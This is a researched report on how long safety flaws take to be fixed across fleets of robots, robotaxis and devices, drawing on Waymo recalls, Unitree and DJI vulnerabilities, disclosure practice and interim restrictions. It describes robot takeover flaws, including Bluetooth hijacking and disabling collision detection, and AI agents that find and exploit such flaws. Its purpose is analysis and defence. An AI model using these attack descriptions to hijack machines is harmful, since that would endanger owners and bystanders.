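# Patch latency and fleet updating for safety flaws in deployed robots, vehicles and devices

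## What happens between finding a flaw and fixing every machine

Patch latency is the time from when someone able to report or fix a safety flaw first learns of it to when a given machine has a working fix. For a fleet, meaning all the units in use that share the same software or model, it runs until a stated proportion of them have the fix. The idea comes from computer security, where the machines are mostly servers, laptops and phones. It applies equally to robots, self-driving cars, drones and household devices that run on AI, but these can injure someone before they are fixed.

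Researchers call such machines embodied AI, which means AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places them between industrial robots, which have bodies but mostly lack autonomy and reasoning, and chatbots, which have some autonomy and reasoning but no body. Embodied systems already deliver packages, patrol public spaces and help in elder-care homes. The best-documented repairs come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because US law requires dated reports of vehicle recalls. Waymo owns and monitors all its cars, so it probably repairs them faster than most makers could.

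### Why a flaw in a machine differs from a flaw in a chatbot

A person can usually ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an embodied system may have moved before anyone can step in. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this difference to the loop between the machine and its surroundings, in which a mistake in perception or planning turns into motion and physics can amplify it before anything corrects it. A car at 100 km/h covers nearly 28 metres in the second after it misreads a lane marking. The harm can also be irreversible, as Perlo and colleagues note, and a later patch does not help anyone already injured.

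Units that share a model also tend to fail in the same situations. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured the effect in language-model agents, which have no bodies. Two agents running the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Agents from different vendors also failed together far more often than they would by chance, so part of the overlap presumably comes from hard missions and would remain if every unit ran a different model.

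As a fleet grows, independent faults average out, but a shared fault does not. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents in finance, showing that adding more agents does not reduce the effect of a common shock, such as a bad model update.

Updates also have to be timed, because a robot's software may need changing while the robot is carrying something or driving. *Rollback* (2026), which trains robots while they work, lets new model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) take effect only between one attempt at a task and the next. A car similarly has to reach a pause in its driving before it can safely replace the software that steers it.

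### Three kinds of flaw

A security vulnerability lets an outsider make a machine do or reveal something its owner never intended. Fortune (2026) reported on Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. He extracted the digital token that proved he owned the vacuum. DJI's servers accepted it as proof of ownership for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, so he could have watched through their cameras.

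A software bug is an error in code that people wrote, and it can cause a failure without an attacker. For example, a delivery robot's route planner might confuse feet with metres and stop the robot in the road before it reaches the kerb.

A harmful learned behaviour comes from training and is not located in any single line of code. Perlo and colleagues imagine, for example, a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not predict that the glass will fall.

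A real flaw can involve more than one of these kinds. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves two parts of the software. An older feature, which had not caused this problem before, kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car. Waymo did not specify which of the two parts, if either, was learned. The case fits the view in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of over 500 works, that safety depends on the whole loop of perceiving, thinking and acting and cannot be confined to a separate module.

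Accidents and attacks can also be hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure in a car's lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light. The kind of flaw still matters for repair. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a public patch for a vulnerability may reveal the weakness to attackers before all users have installed it. Engineers can usually find the faulty lines of code behind a bug, but to fix learned behaviour they may have to retrain the model and then find out what else the retraining changed.

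### The stages of the clock

Fixing a fleet takes eight stages: the flaw first becomes visible; someone recognises it as a flaw; the maker decides to act; engineers build and test a fix; whoever has the authority approves it; the maker delivers it; each unit installs it; and someone confirms that it works. The two Waymo cases show the timing of these stages in practice.

| Stage | School buses | Freeway construction zones |
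|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 22 September 2025 (first known event) | 11 April 2026 (first event in the filing) |
| Recognition | October 2025 | 20 April 2026, and again on 19 May |
| Decision to act | 30 October (urgent fix) | 8 June (recall), after two rounds of restrictions |
| Fix built, tested and approved | By 5 November | By 16 June |
| Delivery and installation | 5 to 17 November | 16 to 29 June |
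| Confirmation | In doubt: regulator's query in November 2026 | In doubt: new incidents from October 2026 |

It is hard to establish when a company recognised a flaw. Waymo's monitoring picked up the school-bus event of 22 September, but the company determined only later that it was the first of a series. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. Waymo decided to send out an urgent fix 38 days after that event, and the installation took 12 days.

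The construction-zone case raises a different difficulty, because it may involve one flaw or two. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving, made some operational changes and lifted the restriction. In May, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. If these events came from one flaw, 70 days passed between the safety committee's first review and the last car's update, but the figure is 41 days if the May behaviour was a new flaw. The filing treats the events together, and the longer figure seems fairer because the recall remedy covers recognition of construction zones in general.

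The date on a recall notice is a poor guide to when the danger began or ended, because a company can decide on a recall well before a fix exists or after the repair is complete. When Waymo reported the construction-zone recall on 12 June, the remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement. In the meantime, Waymo limited where the cars could drive. In the school-bus case, Waymo decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, fifteen days after every affected car had the new software.

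Waymo's internal safety bodies were responsible for approval in both cases. For other machines, an outside regulator may have to consent first, which adds time. Installation can also lag behind delivery if a unit can receive an update without installing it immediately, as when someone postpones a phone update.

Confirmation gets the least attention and may be the stage that fails most often. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026, a year after the fix, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. The construction-zone remedy also fell short. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Waymo recalled 4,488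 vehicles and took its cars off freeways, but did not yet have a permanent fix.

An incident after a fix does not prove that the fix failed. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The children faced the same danger as before, but from a cause that the November software did not address.

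### Latency and exposure

Patch latency depends on which stages the measurement includes. *Aftershock* (2026) studies how flaws in Linux, the software at the core of Android, persist in phones. It measures the delay both from the day Linux developers fix a flaw and from the day the flaw receives a public catalogue entry, typically days or weeks later. The later start gives a shorter delay for the same phone, and both starts leave out the time before any fix existed. Even so, in the eight pairings of flaw and phone model where a fix arrived, it took more than 60 days every time and more than 180 days in four. Nine other pairings still had no fix when the study ended, after a median wait of at least 154 days. An average over finished repairs omits these nine and so understates the delay.

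*REFN* (2025) instead measures time-to-patch from the exposure of a vulnerability to the deployment of a protective fix. It separately measures installation delay, which is how long the device is out of action during the repair. This downtime could matter a good deal for a hospital robot or an ambulance drone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to set a target for getting critical patches onto 100% of affected machines, but warns that careless rollouts can themselves cause downtime.

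The insistence on 100% makes sense once latency is set beside exposure, the total operating time of units that still have the flaw. If a fleet has N units, each of which runs h hours a day, and S(t) is the share still without the fix on day t, then

exposure = N × h × the sum of S(t) over all days.

On a graph of the share repaired against time, known as the installation curve, the sum of S(t) is the area above the curve.

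Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 robots that work ten hours a day. In fleet A, every robot gets the fix on day 10, so exposure is 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 unit-hours. In fleet B, 600 robots get the fix on day 10 and the other 400 get it on day 200. The 600 add 60,000 unit-hours of exposure and the 400 add 800,000, for a total of 860,000. Median latency is ten days in both fleets, but fleet B's exposure is 8.6 times fleet A's.

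An interim restriction reduces exposure without changing latency. For example, if fleet B's operator parks the 400 late robots from day 10 until their fix arrives, exposure falls to 100,000 unit-hours, the same as in fleet A.

Counting from the day someone learns of the flaw, as in this example, understates the total, because cars had the school-bus flaw from the day the August software reached the first of them. Unit-hours are also a rough measure of harm, because some hours are more dangerous than others. A car that mishandles school buses poses no such risk at midnight, and a vulnerability may become far more dangerous the day attackers learn of it.

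### Where the software runs

If a flaw is on the maker's own servers, the maker can fix it there without touching any unit. This is called a server-side fix, and DJI's repair of a flaw affecting its Romo vacuum is a clear example. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* describes the flaw as a "backend validation issue", meaning one on its servers, and says the company found it in late January 2026, before outside researchers reported it. DJI told Popular Science, for its article *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, that it deployed a first patch on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February, and that owners didn't need to do anything. Once the servers stopped accepting the wrong tokens, even vacuums that had been switched off for a month were protected.

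Steering, braking and balance generally have to run on the machine itself, because it cannot wait for a distant computer to reply before it stops. When the flaw is in an on-board model, the maker must send new software to each unit, usually over a wireless network (an over-the-air update), and each unit must install it.

Many machines rely on both on-board software and remote human help. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can consult a person elsewhere, as the Austin incident showed, and the company could retrain its remote assistants or give them new instructions without changing the cars. Its June 2026 remedy combined new on-board software with operational changes that let remote assistants do more to help a car caught in roadworks.

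Running everything on servers would make repair quick, but a mistaken change would also reach every unit at once unless the maker deliberately tried it on a few units first. A lost connection can also stop the machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) models how a fleet of 96 robots recovers from faults, and separates shared failures of cloud computing, or of the link to it, from faults in single robots.

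### Who owns the units

Waymo could update 3,871 cars in 13 days in June 2026 partly because it owned them all. It knew which software each car was running, had no other owners to notify, and could keep the cars off freeways on its own authority while engineers worked on the fix.

A maker that has sold its units lacks most of these powers. It may not know who has a robot now, particularly after a resale. The owner has to keep the machine charged and connected, may also have to accept the update, and can keep using the machine in the meantime. As a result, the last machines tend to be updated long after most of the others, as in fleet B. Ownership matters much less when the maker can fix the flaw on its servers. Customers owned all the Romo vacuums, for example, but DJI repaired the fault without needing them to do anything.

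Hospitals, warehouses and farms that buy robots from a maker and run them as fleets fall between these cases, because one organisation can stop the machines and another can repair them. A hospital can take a robot off the ward within minutes, but it usually has to wait for the maker to correct the software. The maker may have to ask the hospital to stop using the robot until then.

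## Security flaws in robots: from the first report to the maker's fix

Outside researchers find many of the security flaws in robots and usually report them through coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, agrees on a delay with the maker, and publishes the details when the delay is over. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives 90 days as the industry standard for this delay. Ideally, as Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes it, the maker replies, stays in touch and fixes the flaw. But according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), robot makers frequently fail to take responsibility in time, and flaws stay open for several years on average.

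### Two clocks

The danger from a security flaw depends on both patch latency and how long attackers need to learn of the flaw and build a working attack. A route planner that confuses feet with metres is about as dangerous in its third month as in its first, but a security flaw known only to two researchers may do no harm for years and then become dangerous on the day they publish.

A public patch can also help attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the new software with the old and see what the maker changed. FireEye Mandiant, a security company, studied flaws that attackers used in 2018 and 2019. Its research suggests that most of the attacks came before a patch was available or within a few days of its release. A fleet that takes months to install an update would still have been unpatched at that point.

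### Unitree's 2025 flaw

Coordinated disclosure broke down in a well-documented case involving Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. On 14 April 2025 Andreas Makris, a security researcher, found a flaw in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect their robots to Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone within range take full control of a robot. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 among the affected models, which share common firmware, the software built into the machine. A hijacked robot could also attack others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), so an attack could spread from robot to robot with no further human effort.

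*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) contains a dated log of what followed. Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree on 14 May through several email addresses, including those for sales, marketing and personnel. Two weeks later, Unitree created a dedicated security address. It declined an in-person demonstration and a request to lend the researchers a robot. On 26 June it asked for more time.

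On 20 July Unitree acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities but wrote that fixes would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), shortens this to "may take years", which is a little harsher. The researchers heard nothing after 25 July. On 20 September, 129 days after first contact, they published the flaw and a working attack tool.

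This account comes from the researchers, and Unitree did not answer IEEE Spectrum's questions before the article appeared. The researchers had also released some information before September. In July, Makris posted the encryption keys that all the robots shared, before a 90-day delay counted from 14 May would have ended.

Unitree said publicly on 29 September that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would roll them out in the near future. On 7 October AHA! recorded that recent updates did not address the flaw. Both statements can be true, because Unitree did not specify which flaws it had fixed and may not yet have released the fixes to the robots.

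Unitree also said that its robots work offline by default, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Being offline gives little protection against this attack, which came over Bluetooth and did not need the internet. An offline robot also can't download the fix until its owner connects it.

It is unclear whether Unitree ever fixed the flaw completely. In August 2026 the entry in a security company's database, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519*, still listed no fixed version and advised owners to consider disabling Bluetooth. Such entries can be out of date, and indirect evidence suggests a partial fix. When another researcher examined the G1 in 2026, an attacker apparently needed a key specific to each robot, so Unitree had probably replaced the shared key. The Wi-Fi set-up service still had serious weaknesses, though. Unitree most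 likely blocked the 2025 attack at some unannounced date but left the same service open to other attacks.

An owner would have had trouble finding out whether a particular robot was safe. When a maker fixes a flaw without naming the version that contains the fix, neither owners nor anyone trying to measure patch latency can tell when the flaw was fixed.

### The G1 in 2026: one fix on the servers, another on the robot

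Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who examined the G1 in 2026, spent about three months on the robot, a humanoid that costs around $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two ways Laflamme found to take it over. One required access to the robot's local network. The other started over Bluetooth and depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which helped any logged-in customer unlock a G1 without checking that the customer owned it. Someone in control of the robot could switch off its collision detection. Laflamme also showed that a hijacked G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

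This time Unitree cooperated, adding the missing ownership check about two months after the report and paying Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

When Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that any firmware fixed the flaws on the robot itself, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). VulnCheck's advisory for the Bluetooth flaw, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Later versions may be affected too, because 1.5.2 may only be the newest version that anyone had tested. No one has publicly confirmed that a later release fixes the flaw.

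The ownership check was quicker to repair because it needed only a server-side fix, which Unitree could reverse if customers lost access. The new check closed the route a stranger could use to attack someone else's robot, although owners could still get the key to their own.

A firmware fix has to run on every robot, so engineers must test it on the hardware and make sure the robot still walks, balances and connects. The Wi-Fi set-up service is especially awkward to repair because a mistake could leave a robot unable to connect and download a correction. Owners then have to install the new version. Some flaws need both a server fix and a firmware fix. For example, a server fix can stop more keys from being issued, but an attacker who already has a key can still use it until the maker changes the key on the robot.

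Flaws on a server are not always repaired quickly. DJI's flaw, like Unitree's, was a failure to check ownership. DJI completed its repair within about two weeks of finding the flaw, whereas Unitree took about two months. In a December 2025 talk for CCC, a German hackers' association, researchers had already described a flaw in cloud services that let them take over any internet-connected G1, so Unitree had some warning that its servers needed attention.

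A maker's willingness to engage evidently helps, but it does not make firmware easy to change, as the two Unitree cases also show. In 2025 the company was slow to engage, and the firmware stayed vulnerable for months. In 2026 it engaged well, but owners still had no confirmed firmware fix about three months after the report.

### How soon attackers use a known flaw

A widely quoted statistic suggests that attackers now need no time at all. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025, as Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports. The figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp created. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the yearly numbers, from which these are a selection:

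| Year of the flaw | Flaws counted | Median days to exploitation | Exploited on or before the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% |

The table covers only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5% of the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most flaws, so the median of zero does not mean that they use a typical flaw on the day it becomes public.

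The size of the fall is also doubtful. Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that few organisations tracked exploitation in 2018 and that a CVE entry often appears well after a flaw first became public. A late entry can make an ordinary attack look like one that came before disclosure. For 2024, the website counted 320 attacks before disclosure, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. Jericho has a competing product to defend, but the objection about dates is sound. Jericho also found that the website defines the period it measures in two ways, one ending at a confirmed attack and the other when an exploit, meaning code that makes an attack work, becomes available.

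Comparing old years with recent ones is also misleading because recent flaws have been public for less time. The website's figures passed an audit in May 2026, when even a flaw from the first day of 2025 had been public for only about 500 days, so the median for 2025 could not have reached 771 days. Any flaws from 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 will raise the 2025 median.

Other measurements give quite different answers. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that VulnCheck found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 between a flaw's CVE publication and its listing as exploited. Rapid7, which studied severe flaws using a different list, found that the median fell from 8.5 days to five during 2025. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the EU's vulnerability database and got 202 days for flaws published in 2021 and five for those published in 2023. That is weaker support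 than it seems, because 99.8% of the EU's records of exploited flaws also appear in the US government's catalogue, which is one of the website's sources.

The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and AI did not cause most of it. Mayoral-Vilches notes that most of the recorded fall came before 2024, before AI agents were doing this kind of work.

None of these figures is specific to robots. An attacker who must be within Bluetooth range can't quickly reach thousands of machines, and the published accounts of both Unitree flaws describe demonstrations by researchers, not criminal attacks. But these statistics omit any robot flaw without a CVE entry, even if someone exploits it. A maker whose updates take months to reach its fleet should not count on attackers being slow.

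### AI finds flaws and helps to repair them

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI* on an AI agent's search for security flaws in three consumer robots. They gave the agent only the name of each product. Human operators supervised it and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' servers.

The agent helped find 38 flaws: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton, worn to assist walking, and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. The lawnmower's flaws gave access to 267 connected machines. Those in the window cleaner could let someone nearby turn off its suction while it was clinging to a window.

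The work took about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. The comparison was not controlled, and the researchers did not confirm every flaw with a working attack. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which sells a security product for robots and so benefits from alarm about robot security. The finding is still persuasive because many of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords and missing authentication. Such flaws may have survived mainly because few people looked for them, and an agent makes the search easier.

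AI also helps attackers exploit flaws after they are published. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems reproduced working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Mayoral-Vilches describes an April 2024 experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% when it did not. Both percentages would presumably be higher now, because GPT-4 is far behind current models.

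The same abilities can help defenders. In an earlier set of 23 contests between AI agents, which Mayoral-Vilches summarises, the defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion, as a robot's defenders realistically would.

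Mayoral-Vilches (2026) also tested a defensive agent on a G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on the unprotected humanoid and 14% on the protected one. On the lawnmower, its success fell from 75% to 8%. The defensive agent is part of Alias Robotics' own product, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The agent mostly contained attacks, for example by blocking a connection, which may leave the underlying flaw in place.

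AI will probably shorten the search for flaws more than patch latency. An agent can write a candidate fix quickly, but the maker still has to test it on real machines and get it onto every unit. The maker also has to be willing to accept the report, and Hypershell told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". A small company that does accept reports may receive a dozen at once and have to choose which flaw to fix first.

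### Publishing before a fix exists

When a maker does not act, the researcher has to choose between staying silent and warning the public. The main argument for silence is that publication immediately helps attackers, whose attack on a robot could injure someone, while owners may have no fix to install and may never hear the warning.

Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense if nobody else is likely to find it. A 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, estimated that outsiders independently discover 5.7% of undisclosed flaws in a year. At that rate, someone else would have about a 2% chance of finding a given flaw in the 129 days between the first message to Unitree and publication.

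Consumer robots are probably much easier targets than the software in that study. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that a separate human team examined the Hypershell exoskeleton for about five hours and got results similar to the AI agent's. If two teams can find much the same flaws within hours, a third can too. Attackers also keep the flaws they find secret. In a 2012 study, Dumitraș and colleagues found that 18 attacks using undisclosed flaws lasted a median of eight months. If attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mainly leaves owners uninformed.

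Publication can also push the maker to act. Unitree made its public statement nine days after the researchers published. Before that, about ten weeks of private messages, from May to July, had produced no schedule. Publicity is less clearly the cause of the company's better conduct in 2026, because Unitree had advertised for security staff in June 2025, before the flaw became public.

Suppose a maker would take 730 days to fix a flaw kept private, but would finish by day 200 if the flaw were published on day 90. If each day from publication to the fix is k times as dangerous as a day before publication, the total danger from publishing equals that of 90 + 110k days before publication, compared with 730 if the flaw stays private. Publishing is therefore safer only if k is below about 5.8. If the warning leads owners to protect half the robots at once, the threshold doubles to about 11.6. There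 is no good estimate of k for robots. The calculation also assumes that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, so it understates the danger of keeping the flaw private.

The answer also depends on what the researcher publishes. A warning that names the affected models and tells owners to turn off Bluetooth reveals much less than a working attack tool, such as the one Makris and Finisterre released. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues withheld some details of the 38 flaws they reported until patches were ready, although their paper describes many of the flaws quite specifically.

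One argument for releasing the tool is that owners need "to hack the robot to secure it for real", as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum. A published tool might help a robotics laboratory do that, but few ordinary owners could use it. After 129 days without a schedule, a warning seems clearly justified. The case for releasing the tool is weaker, especially as police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing an affected model. Makris said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing and received no answer.

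Some researchers have stopped giving makers any notice. In February 2026, Makris and AHA! published a weakness in how Unitree's robots check that an update is genuine. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), nobody had tried to tell the company, because of its past hostility to such reports. Makris had first approached AHA! 58 days earlier, so Unitree lost nearly two months when it could have started on a fix. A few months later, Laflamme reported privately to Unitree, which repaired its servers before the details came out. A maker's record is a reason to set a firm deadline, but a private report takes the researcher little effort and can give the maker a head start.

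## Restricting machines until the fix is ready

An interim restriction limits where, when or how machines operate until the permanent fix, or remedy, is ready. The advice to Unitree owners to consider turning off Bluetooth is one example. A restriction keeps machines out of the situation in which the flaw does harm, but the flaw remains and becomes dangerous again if the restriction fails or someone lifts it too early.

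The main advantage of a restriction is speed. Engineers may need weeks to work out why a car drives into roadworks, but the operator can keep the car off freeways as soon as it knows the problem happens there.

### Forms and costs

Stopping the whole fleet works against almost any flaw, including one nobody understands yet, but users lose the service and the operator loses its income. Keeping machines out of certain places or weather preserves some of the service and income, but it works only if someone can predict where the flaw will cause trouble. Lowering speed or force makes an accident less severe. A warehouse robot at half speed carries a quarter of its full-speed energy into a collision, but it also makes fewer deliveries.

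An operator can also disable a single function. Turning off Bluetooth blocks the 2025 attack on Unitree's robots, though the owner then can't use Bluetooth to connect the robot to Wi-Fi. Another option is to add human supervision. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that when Waymo stopped freeway rides in November 2026, it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Supervisors cost money, and people who rarely have to step in may do so late.

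Few restrictions work perfectly, so how long they last matters. If a restriction prevents 90% of dangerous situations, 200 days under it carry as much risk as 20 days without it.

A restriction can make people less safe in other ways. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, a passenger who has to take an ordinary taxi instead is in more danger. A freeway ban also moves trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. But a road worker in a closed lane still faces a specific danger, however safe the cars are on average. A narrow restriction therefore makes sense when the dangerous situation is easy to recognise in advance, while stopping the cars entirely makes sense when it is not.

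### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. These restrictions covered all 3,791 affected cars by the end of the day. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

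Waymo and NHTSA both call this measure an "interim remedy", which is slightly misleading because any car that received it might still have driven into the same water. A count of cars with the measure would have shown 100% on the first day. However, in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the interim measure but required an amended report because Waymo had not described a remedy.

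The restriction failed in Atlanta on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell during the rush hour. One car needed recovery and "a handful" of others got stuck for a while. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory. The company used other inputs besides these alerts, but the restriction evidently depended on knowing about a flood beforehand.

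Better forecasts would not have solved the whole problem. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times during one ride. The first time, the car pulled over into a flooded church car park, but the restriction, as Waymo had described it, applied only to fast roads. The second time, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather service predicts, and Waymo did not answer.

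By 21 May Waymo had gone further and halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been closed since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in Atlanta resumed later that month.

It is unclear whether or when Waymo released the final remedy. On 21 May, 31 days after the San Antonio event, Waymo was still working on flood detection (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). No later filing with a completion date appears to be public. Waymo may have included the remedy in a routine software release.

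In November 2026, seven months after the recall, Waymo still relied on keeping its cars away from floods, and events in San Francisco that month suggest that any remedy was incomplete. Waymo paused service there on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to another pause from 23 November, before forecast rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

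### Construction zones: 79 days from first event to last update

In the freeway case, Waymo tried a restriction, lifted it and had to impose another. Waymo's report to NHTSA gives most of the dates.

| Dates in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 April | 9 | Six entries into closed freeway zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, before Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review |
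| 20 April to 18 May | 28 | First restriction, operational changes and return to freeways |
| 18 to 19 May | 1 | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area, then a committee decision to restrict freeway driving again |
| 19 May to 8 June | 20 | Investigation, ending in the decision to recall |
| 8 to 16 June | 8 | Remaining work before the new software went out |
| 16 to 29 June | 13 | Installation on all cars capable of driverless operation |

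Installation took only 13 of the 79 days. Almost half the time, 38 days, passed before the committee ordered the second restriction. The delay may have been longer, because Tolomia dates the suspension of freeway rides to 21 May, two days after the committee met.

According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the first restriction covered only Phoenix, a limit that Waymo's report does not mention. The flaw had first caused incidents in Phoenix, but the same software was also running elsewhere. If the article is correct, cars in the Bay Area kept using freeways with the flaw throughout those 38 days.

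Waymo also lifted the first restriction without a software remedy. Its operational changes improved how it learned of and responded to freeway closures, which addressed the missed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. But the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway, and the company later found that the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better information about closures would not necessarily correct that fault. The committee set a stricter condition for lifting the second restriction, requiring engineers to identify and address the root causes first.

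A period without incidents is weak evidence that a flaw is gone. If a flaw causes an average of one incident a month, and incidents occur independently, a given month has a 37% chance of passing without one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. That is reasonable if only updated cars went back, but the report does not include this detail. The next incidents in Waymo's November recall began on 1 October, 98 days after cars started returning to freeways.

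After those incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson said the new incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance".

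In April and June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return. In California, the DMV now makes that decision, and it wants proof that the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the department has given no timeline. An outside check may well lengthen the restriction, but Waymo had already returned its cars to freeways too early twice. The cars had caused no collisions or injuries in closed lanes, so the reason for caution is the risk to workers there.

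### Cruise stops its whole fleet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to stop all its driverless cars in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused driverless service across the country. Its cars had kept operating in public with the flaw for 24 days after the crash. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still.

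Cruise had a software remedy for its cars' response to a crash within weeks, but its driverless service never returned. The DMV said that Cruise had not at first disclosed that its car had dragged a woman, and new software could not restore the regulator's trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### When stopping is dangerous

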